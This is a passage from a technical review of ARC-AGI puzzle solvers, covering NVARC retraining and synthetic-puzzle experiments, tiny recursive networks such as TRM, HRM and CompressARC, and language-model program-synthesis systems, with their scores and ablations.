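The average of 28.96% comes from four runs, which scored between 28.47% and 29.86%. Other configurations varied more. Across all the configurations Nguyen and Trinh repeated, the standard deviation was 1.94 percentage points, or about two tasks out of 120. A difference of two points between single runs may therefore be luck.

They then trained the released model further on 1,920 records covering all the real tasks with public answers: 800 from ARC-AGI-1, 1,000 from the ARC-AGI-2 training set and 120 from its public evaluation set. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks reappear in ARC-AGI-2, so the records covered only 1,147 different tasks. They used 16 views of each record, and the training took ten hours on one L4 card. The resulting model averaged 31.72% over 22 runs.

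The gain of nearly three points is well supported, but its source is less clear. NVARC had already trained on Re-ARC's examples of 400 of these rules. The 120 public evaluation tasks are the closest match to the hidden ones, since the Foundation chose them to be equally difficult. Training on them may have produced most of the gain, but Nguyen and Trinh don't report a score on the hidden tasks for a model trained without them.

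Next, they changed how the solver uses its 12 hours. The original gives every task up to 20 minutes. The new version starts with the tasks it expects to need the least computation and allows each one between 20 and 50 minutes, depending on how much time remains. It also lets three of the four cards process longer tasks. Five runs averaged 33.06%, and the best reached 34.86%. The further gain of 1.33 points is within the normal variation between runs, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than the gain from real tasks.

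### Checking that rules differ and that puzzles have one answer

Nguyen and Trinh also wanted to know whether better synthetic puzzles would help. They wrote 12,000 rules as short programs in a domain-specific language. One rule takes the three topmost objects, lines up their upper-right corners and keeps the cells that all three cover. They chose the rules by searching through the domain-specific language, without using a language model.

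To detect duplicates, they ran each program on a fixed set of test grids and recorded its outputs. A new rule had to differ from every accepted rule on at least three grids, even after rotation or reflection. Under this test, "use the colour in the left column" and "use the colour of the one coloured cell" count as different rules if enough of the grids have the coloured cell on the right.

They tried 89,600 programs, each with different code, for the 10,000 rules of the language's second version. About 39% behaved exactly like another program, or like a rotated or reflected version of one. Only 37,102 passed all the checks. A large collection of puzzles may therefore contain far fewer rules than programs, and this could be true of NVARC's 103,000.

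They next checked whether each puzzle's five demonstrations and one test pair fit only the correct rule. They compared that rule with up to eight accepted rules that behave similarly, and with every program that differs from the correct one in a single element. Each of these rivals had to fail on at least two of the six pairs. If a rival failed only on the test pair, all five demonstrations would fit both rules, which is the flaw in the two-by-two puzzle.

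A puzzle also had to be one that none of 12 simple shortcuts, such as cropping the input or swapping two colours, could solve. Every step of its program had to affect the output in at least two pairs. The generator produced a valid puzzle for 71% of the rules it attempted. With up to eight puzzles per rule, the corpus grew to 95,993.

These checks cover only the rival rules on the list, so another rule may still fit the demonstrations. Nobody tested whether people could solve the puzzles. The released NVARC model solved only 2 of 30 without test-time training and 6 with it.

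### Synthetic puzzles did not improve the retrained model

The table gives the semi-private scores of models that Nguyen and Trinh trained from NVARC's released version. Some trained on the 95,993 puzzles, and others trained on puzzles from two simpler generators. One generator is a catalogue of 591 puzzle mechanisms. The other has only 72 programs but covers every size of input grid equally.

| Further training | Runs | Average score |
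|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 28.96% |
| 1,920 real records | 22 | 31.72% |
| Real records, then a mix with 25% from the catalogue | 1 | 29.31% |
| Mix with 86% from the catalogue | 1 | 28.47% |
| 1,920 real records and 95,993 corpus puzzles | 1 | 28.61% |
| 1,920 real records and 5,580 synthetic puzzles | 1 | 28.06% |
| Mainly 36,000 puzzles with balanced grid sizes | 2 | 26.88% |

Every model trained with synthetic puzzles scored below the average of the model trained on real tasks alone. Most were run only once, so no single result is convincing, but it is unlikely that all of them were unlucky. Running a model trained on the full corpus on some of the cards, alongside the real-task model, did not help either, and five such runs averaged 30.53%.

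The model trained on balanced grid sizes improved from 5.8% to 61.7% accuracy on new puzzles from the same 72 programs. However, it did not improve on 30 real ARC evaluation tasks, where it got 8 of 47 test grids right, down from 9.

The comparison with the full corpus is not entirely fair, because the model trained on it may have done worse from having less practice with real tasks, whatever the quality of the synthetic ones. Nguyen and Trinh list two views per puzzle for that training, compared with 16 for the real-task model. If the real tasks also got two views each, they made up only about 2% of the examples. The run with 25% catalogue puzzles avoids most of this problem, since it started from the real-task model and kept mostly real tasks. It still lost 2.4 points, but that result comes from a single run.

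### How the corpus differs from real tasks

Nguyen and Trinh measured their puzzles against ARC-AGI-2 and found large differences:

| Property | Corpus | ARC-AGI-2 training | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output has the same shape as the input | 10.2% | 65.9% | 69.8% |
| Output is larger than the input | 0% | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Median number of cells in the input | 750 | 100 | 361 |
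| Black is the input's most common colour | 10.0% | 66.8% | 34.5% |
| Output uses only colours from its input | 100% | 69.8% | 87.9% |
| All outputs in a task have the same shape | 0.2% | 41.3% | 20.0% |

In a typical real task, the solver changes part of a picture and leaves the rest alone, while in the corpus it usually extracts something from a large picture and draws it on a smaller grid. The corpus also differs in giving each pair a new set of colours, with a strip of ten cells at the edge of the input as a key to which colour plays which part. Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks have keys too, but their form changes from task to task. A model can learn to read the corpus's strip once and apply that skill to every puzzle in the corpus.

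Some of these differences come from the checks. Almost a quarter of the smaller outputs in the ARC-AGI-2 training set are pieces cut from the input. The corpus has hardly any such outputs because the generator rejected puzzles that cropping could solve. It also required at least two output shapes in nearly every puzzle. The checks make it harder to solve a puzzle by accident, but they also exclude many puzzles that would look normal in ARC.

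The corpus puzzles also have narrower rules. ARC-AGI-2 tasks often combine rules, but each corpus puzzle has only one, and its steps always run in the same order. The language has no way to make a step depend on context, beyond choices such as selecting the largest object.

### General skill or resemblance

These results make it hard to believe that any large supply of logical puzzles improves a solver's general reasoning. If it did, 95,993 puzzles with thousands of distinct rules should have helped at least a little. The ARChitects also list synthetic data among the things they tried in 2025 with little success.

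However, practice does carry over to new rules in some cases. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, using small networks that they trained from scratch rather than building on an existing language model. They wrote Re-ARC2, a set of generators for all 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks. Their network solved 18.6% of the public evaluation tasks without synthetic data, 28.5% with generated examples of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 37.2% with Re-ARC2.

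Re-ARC2 contains new examples of the training rules but no new rules, so the network doubled its score without practising the evaluation rules. Seeing each training rule in more situations may have helped it learn what the rule depends on. It may also have become more accurate at common operations that many evaluation tasks also use, such as copying a shape or filling an enclosed area.

The larger gain from Re-ARC2 suggests that resemblance to the evaluation tasks matters, because Re-ARC2's rules come from the same version of the benchmark. But Re-ARC2 also covers 1,000 tasks to Re-ARC's 400, so greater variety could explain the difference. These networks also had far less earlier training than NVARC's model, so they had more to gain.

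Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues used different puzzles. They generated 2.3 million using symmetries, different orders of reading the cells, and cellular automata, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. They also used other public collections of ARC-like puzzles. Their model has about 200 million weights, a twentieth as many as NVARC's, yet it scored 27.08% on the semi-private set, almost the same as NVARC's 2025 entry. A solver evidently does not need NVARC's puzzles to score this well.

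Much of that team's progress came from how it trained the model. The team trained for a very long time, hoping the model would move from memorising to generalising, and the score rose from 12.08% to 19.86%. Having the model read the grid in two orders raised it to 25%, and also training it to clean up corrupted grids accounted for the rest of the gain. The team made these changes in sequence during the contest, so the figures are a rough guide to what each one contributed.

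The evidence suggests that invented puzzles teach a solver operations and habits it can use on new rules, provided the puzzles are similar enough to ARC's. Language models may be good at writing suitable puzzles because they start from real examples and probably have ARC puzzles in their training data. This is still much less efficient than the learning Chollet set out to test, since people can solve ARC puzzles without millions of practice samples.

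The experiments don't show what "enough like ARC" means. Nguyen and Trinh's corpus differs from real ARC tasks both in its rules and in its grid sizes, colours and output shapes, and either kind of difference could have made it useless. A fairer test would put the corpus's rules into grids that look like ARC's, or ARC's rules into grids that look like the corpus's.

It is also unclear how much NVARC's own puzzles contributed to its win. Its 2025 score was well above that of the ARChitects' improved 2024 design, but the two teams used different base models and training. Nguyen and Trinh always started from the released model, which had already seen more than 100,000 puzzles and may have had little left to learn from more. To measure the contribution directly, someone would have to train the same Qwen model on real tasks alone, then add increasing numbers of NVARC's puzzles and test each version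 on the hidden set.

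## Tiny networks trained from scratch

The winners of the 2024 and 2025 contests both started with a language model trained on a vast amount of text, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability came from ARC puzzles. Other researchers have done without a language model and trained small networks from random weights, using only ARC puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, less than 1/500 as many as NVARC's language model, and solves about 45% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solves 20%.

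### A network that revises its own answer

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published in June 2025. HRM has 27 million weights, split between a slow "planning" module and a fast "working" module. Sapient based this design on the brain. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single network of only two layers and dropped the biological justification.

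While it works on a puzzle, TRM stores a current answer and a hidden state. The answer is a draft of the whole output grid. The hidden state is a block of numbers that does not correspond to any grid, and Jolicoeur-Martineau compares it to a chain of thought, because it carries information about how the network arrived at its draft. The network updates both of them repeatedly:

```
answer, state = fixed starting values
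repeat 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            state = network(input, answer, state)
        answer = network(answer, state)
    if training:
        compare answer with the true output
        adjust the weights
```

The same network does both jobs. It updates the state when it receives the input grid and does the other job when it doesn't. Each of the 16 rounds uses the network 21 times, so a full run applies 672 layers in sequence, although TRM stores only two. Like the ARChitects' 2025 model, TRM predicts every cell at once and can change any of them later.

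TRM adjusts its weights after every round, an important part of the method called deep supervision, and starts the next round from the answer and state it has just produced. It therefore practises improving drafts of all qualities, including its own bad ones. Training only on the final answer would take a great deal of memory, because the error signal would have to travel back through hundreds of layers. TRM also learns to predict whether its draft is already correct, and during training it uses this prediction to move on early to another example.

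On the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 44.6% and 7.8%, while HRM scored 40.3% and 5.0%. An ordinary network of HRM's size, which predicts the output in a single pass, scored 21.0% and 0%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM's design choices on very hard Sudoku puzzles. A two-layer network scored 87.4% and a four-layer one 79.5%, probably because the larger network overfitted its 1,000 training puzzles. But performance on Sudoku is a poor guide to performance on ARC. The version of TRM that scored 87.4% on Sudoku scored only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1, while another version scored 74.7% on Sudoku and 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

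### A label in place of the demonstrations

The ARChitects' language model takes a task's demonstrations as input every time it answers, while HRM and TRM receive only one input grid and a label, which is a list of numbers that stands for the task.

Suppose the two-by-two puzzle has label 57. In training, the network receives label 57 with each of the three demonstration inputs, and training adjusts the weights and the numbers in the label until the network outputs all 1s, all 4s and all 6s. To answer the puzzle, the network receives label 57 with the test input, so any information about the rule has to be in the label or the weights.

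A label is useless until the network has trained on it, so HRM and TRM must train on the demonstrations of the tasks they will be tested on. HRM's training set had 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 from ConceptARC and the 400 public evaluation tasks without their test outputs. Both solvers also create up to 1,000 altered views of each task, each with its own label. They then solve all the views, reverse the alterations and submit the most common grids.

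TRM uses 512 numbers for each of these labels, so 960 tasks in 1,000 views each could need about 490 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network itself has. In an undated post called *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer Vakde argues that "7M" is therefore misleading and makes TRM sound less like a lookup table than it is. Vakde would call it 7 million "active" weights, since the network uses only one label at a time.

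Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested what the labels do by replacing them in a trained TRM. Its score fell from 40% to zero, whether they used a random label or the same blank one for every task. They suggest that the label works as a key that retrieves a program for the task, which the network then runs, though they did not examine the network's internals to check this.

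They also write that the evaluation tasks' labels do not overlap with the training labels. This conflicts with ARC Prize's description of HRM, the model TRM is based on. It is also hard to reconcile with their own result, because a label the network had never trained on should be no more useful than a random one.

### What drives the scores

After HRM attracted millions of views online, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it. Its *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on that of ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score is nine points below HRM's 41% on the public set, but the two sets were never matched in difficulty. ARC Prize argues that a model overfitted to the public tasks would have scored much lower, perhaps 10%.

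The Foundation then changed HRM one part at a time, and Roye-Azar and colleagues later did something similar with TRM. The table gives scores on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. The figures in the first two rows come from the Foundation's analysis, as quoted by Jolicoeur-Martineau.

| Model | Change | Full version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Ordinary transformer in place of the two modules | 39.0% | 35.7% |
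| HRM | Training without repeated rounds | 39% | 19% |
| HRM | Training on the 400 evaluation tasks only | 41% | 31% |
| TRM | One attempt instead of a vote over 1,000 views | 40.00% | 29.25% |
| TRM | Answer taken after the first recursion step | 40.50% | 38.25% |

The brain-inspired modules that gave HRM its name and much of its publicity add little to its performance. A transformer, the standard design for language models, does almost as well, and HRM's small advantage may come from its extra computation. Repeated rounds help far more, but mainly during training. ARC Prize compared two models that each answered in a single round, and the one trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than the one trained with only one.

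TRM seems to behave the same way, since it has most of its right answers after one recursion step. (The study doesn't make fully clear whether a step means one update of the hidden state or a full round.) So the network probably doesn't work through hard puzzles over many rounds, at least on ARC-AGI-1. Revision appears to help in training but to be much less necessary afterward. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that it reduces overfitting but acknowledges having no theory of why.

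Voting added nearly 11 points to TRM's score. ARC Prize found that HRM's score fell only slightly when it voted over fewer views, so the first few views may provide most of the benefit. Altered copies matter more in training, though HRM scored nearly as well with 300 of them as with 1,000, and came within 4% of its full score with 30.

Training on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations also seems to be essential. Roye-Azar and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights on the public training tasks, but not on those demonstrations, and it solved about 2% of the evaluation tasks. They take this as a sign that TRM's design suits ARC better, but TRM had trained on the demonstrations, so the comparison is not a fair test of the designs.

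The small transformers in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* show the difference more clearly. One with 50 million weights solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks in a single attempt. It solved 47.75% with test-time training, 128 candidate answers generated from altered views of each task, and two guesses. Several techniques together produced that gain. A model almost nine times as large, but with less training, solved only 9.25% in a single attempt.

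### Learning from one puzzle

CompressARC learns only from the puzzle it is solving. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) give each puzzle a new network with random weights and train it for 2,000 steps on that puzzle's grids, leaving out the test output. This takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and the same training produces the network's answer.

The method relies on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of data is the one that lets you write the data down in the least space. In the two-by-two puzzle, each cell has one of ten colours, so it takes about 3.3 bits to record. The three demonstration outputs have 12 cells, which take about 40 bits. A rule that generates them from the inputs saves space if it takes fewer than 40 bits to state.

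Listing the 12 cells doesn't help predict the test output. Neither does a rule with a separate case for each demonstration, such as "if there is a 1 at the top left, fill the grid with 1s; if there is a 4 at the bottom left, fill it with 4s". Each case makes the description longer, so a shorter description has to use something the demonstrations have in common, which is also the part most likely to apply to a new input.

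The shortest rule can still be wrong, because which rule is shortest depends on the language in which we write the rules. "Use the colour in the left column" is about as short as the intended rule, "use the colour of the one coloured cell". If the language has a word for "coloured cell" but needs several steps to pick out a column, the intended rule is shorter.

*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) had already applied the principle to ARC, using explicit descriptions of grids. It adds the length of the model M to the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained in the data D:

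L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

Finding the shortest description usually means searching through a huge number of candidates. Liao and Gu avoid this by turning the length into a quantity that ordinary neural-network training can reduce bit by bit. Their network takes a block of random numbers, z, and generates the complete puzzle from it, including all the inputs, all the outputs and a guess at the test output. Training minimises

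L = KL(N(μ, Σ), N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids)

The cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions. A cell takes 0.014 bits if the network assigned its true colour a 99% probability, and 3.3 bits if it assigned 10%. The unknown test output adds no bits, whatever the network predicts for it.

The other term is the space needed to specify z. By default each number in z is pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which takes no bits but carries no information about the puzzle. To record a fact, such as the position of a line, training has to shift the mean (μ) or narrow the spread (Σ), and the KL divergence measures how many bits this takes. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 takes about 5.5 bits. Storing a fact in z is worthwhile only if it saves more bits elsewhere than it uses.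 In practice, Liao and Gu give the cross-entropy more weight than the KL term.

This only approximates the shortest description. CompressARC trains a separate set of 76,000 weights for each puzzle, but its objective treats the space needed to store them as a constant. Even at one bit each, the weights would take more space than a list of all the cells in most ARC puzzles. CompressARC therefore looks for a short description among those that use its network, and that description may be long by other measures.

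The network's design also serves as the language in which the rules are written, and Liao and Gu put a lot of work into it. Rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle changes the network's output in the same way, so it needs no altered copies of the puzzle. Its built-in operations include shifting a grid by one cell and carrying the highest value along a row. It can store separate tables for different kinds of fact, such as which colour goes with which direction. Liao and Gu did not train the network on the public training puzzles, but they used those puzzles to decide what to build into it.

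CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. An ordinary image network, a U-Net, solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles after training on the same demonstrations. The U-Net lacked both CompressARC's special design and its description-length objective, so we can't tell which of them accounts for the gap.

### Reading a rule out of the network

Liao and Gu followed one puzzle closely. Light blue lines divide its input grid into nine boxes. In the output, the top box is red, the bottom blue, the right green, the left yellow and the middle magenta, while the corners stay black.

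After 50 training steps, the network had copied the light blue lines into its answer. By step 150 it was giving neighbouring cells similar colours, and by step 200 the lines were separating the patches of colour. At step 350 the four side boxes had the right colours, though some spilled over the lines and the middle was still uncertain. By step 1,500 the answer was nearly always right.

Of the 18 tables in z, 14 had fallen to zero information. The other four contained the positions of the dividing lines and a list matching each colour to a direction, which is very close to how a person would describe the puzzle. In some other runs, one of these four tables also dropped to zero, and the network usually failed to recover.

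This is much clearer evidence of a learned rule than anyone has found in the language models that won the contests. Coverage in the training data can't easily explain it either, because there were no other puzzles to copy from. But Liao and Gu designed the network to have a table for colours and directions, which partly explains why it found such a neat rule. On Chollet's definition, CompressARC needs extremely little experience but a lot of built-in knowledge.

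CompressARC fails when a puzzle needs an operation the network lacks. One training puzzle requires extending a pattern from the edge of the grid to the centre. CompressARC continues the pattern correctly for a short distance and then guesses.

### One puzzle or four hundred

HRM kept most of its score when ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks from its training, leaving only the 400 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize concluded that HRM transferred little between tasks and mostly learned each task's solution from that task's own demonstrations. It described HRM as a form of test-time training without pretraining, much like CompressARC.

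However, training on some of the 400 evaluation tasks could have helped HRM solve others. The Foundation did not have time to train HRM on each task separately, but predicted that doing so would lower its score to about CompressARC's level.

Vakde has since tried this with a different model, a fairly standard transformer with no recursive loop. It trains from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and scores 44% on the public evaluation set, about the same as TRM, for 67 cents of computing in total. When Vakde trained it on each task separately, the score fell to 20%.

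The prediction therefore looks right, but ARC Prize's conclusion that training on one task helps little with others looks too strong. In Vakde's model, more than half the score depends on training on many tasks together. A single task has perhaps three demonstrations, from which an untrained network must learn both what an object is and what to do with it. It can learn the common ideas from other tasks. CompressARC may not need other tasks because its designers built in some of those ideas by hand.

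Two more of Vakde's tests show how much the representation matters. Without task labels, the score fell to 24%. It fell by the same amount when the model received each cell's position in a single line of text instead of its position in three dimensions. The model without labels still solved some tasks, unlike TRM when it was given the wrong labels. Perhaps this is because Vakde retrained the model without labels, so it could learn to recognise tasks in some other way.

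### Is this training on the test?

Many people objected that Vakde's model had trained on the test. Vakde replies that "training on the test" means training on the test outputs, which the model never received. ARC gives every solver the demonstrations and the test input, so solvers may learn from both. ARC Prize makes the same point about HRM. Posting on Hacker News as evilmathkid, Vakde compares the model to a student who takes a textbook into the exam and learns the subject there, within the time allowed.

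An earlier version of the model, which Vakde describes in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5% for $2. It drew a further complaint because it also trained on the test inputs, by learning to predict input grids. Vakde still considers this legitimate but removed it from the new version, partly to avoid the argument. Putting it back would leave the score at around 40%.

Some critics also cited the Foundation's testing policy, which says that the test taker must not know what the test will be. Vakde reads this as a restriction on the system's designer, who might otherwise build in knowledge of particular tasks.

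This defence is convincing for the hidden sets, because nobody on the team has seen the tasks and all the learning takes place during the run. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in such a run, which took more than nine hours, including training. The defence is weaker for the public evaluation set, where developers can try many designs and keep whichever scores best. Vakde's 44% and TRM's 44.6% are both scores on the public set.

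Vakde sees some merit in another criticism, that the model trains on all the test tasks at once. A person working on the first puzzle in a test usually cannot study the demonstrations in the other 399. The 20% score from separate training is therefore the better comparison with a solver that sees one puzzle at a time.

Needing a trained label for every puzzle is also inconvenient. TRM's training took about three days on four NVIDIA H100 cards, far more computing than the contest allows. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) describes training TRM in advance and then adapting it to the hidden tasks during the contest run. A model that scored 10% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set scored 6.67% on the semi-private set.

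McGovern got the best results by adjusting all the weights, and training only the new labels did worse. A task's rules are therefore probably spread across its label and the rest of the network. If the label contained the whole program and the network only ran it, training new labels should have been enough.

### Grids as pictures

TRM and CompressARC both work on the whole grid at once, but neither uses standard computer vision methods. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats each task as turning one image into another. The group's solver, VARC, scales up the input grid, places it at a random position on a larger canvas and predicts a colour for every pixel. Vision researchers use much the same method to mark which pixels in a photograph belong to a road or a car.

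The canvas lets VARC train on shapes in different places and at different sizes. A standard image network also tends to group neighbouring pixels and treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. Both tendencies help in ARC, where many rules concern connected objects. VARC starts from random weights, trains only on ARC data and then trains again on each test task. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, well above TRM and Vakde's model.

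*Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026), which builds on VARC, warns that a network trained only on pixels often picks up accidental patterns in the layout, the same kind of error as the left-column rule. The paper proposes matching the network's visual features with written descriptions of the tasks during training. A language model edits the descriptions and another pretrained network encodes them, so the solver no longer learns from ARC grids alone.

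### The harder puzzles

These methods do much worse on ARC-AGI-2. On its public evaluation set, Vakde's model scores 7%, slightly less than TRM, and ARC Prize reports about 4% for CompressARC. A small network may not be able to learn several combined rules from only a few demonstrations.

More training and more data seem to help. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports about 15% on the public set for a TRM trained for twice as long, with Re-ARC's extra examples added. Trelis made both changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

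A network trained from scratch did much better in the 2026 contest. Faisal reports that it scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with 76 million weights, a thousand times as many as CompressARC. NVARC's winning entry had scored 27.64% on the same leaderboard a year earlier, using a language model about 50 times as large. Even the best run of Nguyen and Trinh's improved version scored slightly lower.

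So matching the 2025 winner doesn't require a pretrained language model. But Faisal doesn't name the entrant or explain the method, and a model "trained from scratch" could still have been trained on millions of invented puzzles. Without knowing the training data, we can't tell whether this model learned more from each puzzle than NVARC's did or was trained on more suitable puzzles. It still scored almost 50 points below the 85% target.

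## Solvers that search for a program

The ARChitects, NVARC and the tiny networks all predict the answer grid directly. Other solvers first write the rule as a program, an approach called program synthesis. With commercial language models, this approach reached nearly 80% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025. Two well-documented attempts to use it within that year's contest limits solved almost none of ARC-AGI-2.

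### Trying every combination

With unlimited computing power, a solver could try one program after another until it found one that fits the demonstrations. Lewis Hemens, who worked on the 2025 contest, calls this kind of search "horribly inefficient" in the research review *ARC-AGI 2025*. A small example shows why. Suppose a domain-specific language has five operations:

```
crop      cut the grid down to the smallest box around its coloured cells
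double    replace every cell with a two-by-two block of the same colour
flip      mirror the grid from left to right
turn      rotate the grid by a quarter turn
left      keep only the left half of the grid
```

No single operation solves the two-by-two puzzle, in which one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid. Of the 25 chains of two operations, only "crop, double" and "double, crop" reproduce all three demonstrations. In the first demonstration, crop leaves a single 1, and double turns it into a block of four. Both chains also get the test right.

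One of the 125 chains of three is "left, crop, double". Like the left-column rule, it fits the demonstrations but fails on the test. A search that tries short chains first finds a correct program before reaching this one.

A language with *n* operations allows *n*<sup>L</sup> chains of length L, so each extra step multiplies the work by *n*:

| Steps in the chain | Chains with 5 operations | Chains with 142 operations |
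|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 142 |
| 2 | 25 | 20,164 |
| 3 | 125 | 2.9 million |
| 4 | 625 | 407 million |
| 5 | 3,125 | 58 billion |

Johan Sokrates Wind, who won the 2020 contest as icecuber, used one of the larger languages. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), it has 42 functions, or 142 counting variants such as a separate "erase" for each colour. Wind's program tries chains of up to four steps and can end up with 10 million candidate pieces for one task. That is far fewer than the 407 million possible four-step chains, partly because different chains often produce the same grid, as when flipping a grid twice in the same direction restores the original.

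Each function takes one grid and returns one grid. This keeps the search manageable, but a chain of functions can't combine two grids. Wind therefore added a second stage that layers the grids the chains produce. It picks the grid that best matches the cells not yet matched, lets the other layers show through its transparent parts, and then looks for another grid to add.

The program ran offline and solved 20.6% of the private tasks. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) points out that much of its skill came from Wind, who chose the operations after solving 200 ARC tasks by hand. The paper also found that, on two groups of tasks, the program's search explored over 2 million nodes for each task it solved. A rival solver that reasons about objects explored about a thousandth as many, though it solved fewer tasks.

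According to the paper, Wind's program often overfits. On 31 tasks about moving objects, it reproduced all the demonstrations in 21 but got the test right in only 15. It did not show this pattern on 62 recolouring tasks, where it reproduced all the demonstrations in 23 and got the test right in 28. It can get more tests right because it can submit an answer even if nothing fits the demonstrations perfectly. Wind did not think the solution brought anyone closer to artificial general intelligence, according to a remark quoted in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The runner-up used a similar method, with 50 hand-written operations and a genetic algorithm to search for good chains of them.

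### Letting a language model propose the programs

A blind search has no way to favor one chain of operations over another. Given the puzzle, a language model can propose programs that seem likely to fit. It can also write them in Python, so nobody has to decide in advance which operations the puzzles will need.

Ryan Greenblatt showed how far this could go in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, published in June 2024. The method has three stages:

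1. GPT-4o receives the task as images and as text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning. It writes about 5,000 programs.
2. The solver runs them on the demonstrations and picks the 12 whose outputs come closest. It shows GPT-4o the differences between the actual and correct outputs and asks for about 3,000 corrected versions.
3. The programs that reproduce every demonstration vote on the test output.

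The first stage alone solved 37% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks, and the corrections raised this to 50%. Each doubling of the number of fresh programs added only about 3 percentage points, so Greenblatt estimates that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken 100,000 fresh programs. These scores allow three guesses; with two, the final score was 48%.

Many of the failures had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o misread the colours in larger grids and often placed things one cell off. These mistakes may partly explain why corrections helped so much, since a program with sound logic and a small error is easy to repair.

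Chollet argued that language models don't learn anything new after training. Greenblatt replies that a search through 6,000 random Python programs would get nowhere, so GPT-4o's proposals must already be close to the right program. To get that close, the model must pick up something about the rule from the demonstrations in its prompt. In comments that a reader quotes under the post, Chollet classes the method as program synthesis, with a neural network's intuition guiding the search to the right area. Both men describe a model that narrows the search and a check that runs the code, but they disagree on whether narrowing the search counts as learning.

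GPT-4o might also have seen the public tasks in training, though Greenblatt doubts that this mattered much. ARC Prize reports that a smaller run, with 2,048 programs per task, scored 43% on the Foundation's leaderboard for systems with internet access. Greenblatt estimates that cutting the number of programs by three quarters should lower the score by about 6 points, so 43% is roughly what one would expect if memorization had not raised the score on the public tasks.

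### Evolving programs, then instructions

Greenblatt's solver revised its programs once. Jeremy Berman made revision the core of the method in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 writes a first generation of Python programs, and the solver ranks them first by how many demonstrations they get completely right, then by how many individual cells they get right. The model then writes improved versions of each of the best programs, which form the next generation. After up to four generations and 500 programs, the solver submits the outputs of the two best programs as its guesses.

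Keeping only the highest-scoring programs can discard a useful idea. If 30 programs solve the first two demonstrations and one other program solves only the third, a solver that keeps the top ten loses the only program that solves the third. Berman therefore ran a second track that put several parent programs into one prompt, including, for each demonstration, at least one that solves it, and asked the model to combine them.

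The system scored 53.6%. Berman tested whether the generations helped by comparing two methods on 60 training tasks. Writing 200 programs at once solved 42 tasks, and writing four generations of 50 solved 45. The difference of three tasks could easily be luck, although several of the extra solutions came from later generations.

In 2025 Berman kept this structure but replaced the Python with plain English. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, xAI's Grok 4 writes up to 40 sets of instructions per task. Other copies of the model follow them on the demonstration inputs, and the solver scores the resulting grids. Berman made the change because many ARC-AGI-2 rules are awkward to express in Python. The new version scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 16% for the best language model by itself at the time.

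English makes the check less reliable, however, because a model can misapply correct instructions, while a Python interpreter runs code exactly as written. Guillermo Barbadillo, another contestant, makes this objection in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (2025) and sees no clear advantage in English, since any description can also be written as code.

The scores support Barbadillo on this point. Eric Pang's 2025 system used Grok 4 to write Python and built a library of reusable programs as it went. It did almost as well as Berman's on ARC-AGI-1 and cost less. The table shows four systems. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) estimates the costs of the first three. All four systems called commercial models over the internet, so none could enter the prize contest.

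| System | Writes | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Python | GPT-4o | 50% (public sample) | about $400 |
| Berman, 2024 | Python | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.6% | about $29 |
| Pang, 2025 | Python | Grok 4 | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Berman, 2025 | English | Grok 4 | 79.6% | $8.42 |

The jump between the two years is about the same in either language, so most of it probably came from the stronger model.

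### Training a model on its own attempts

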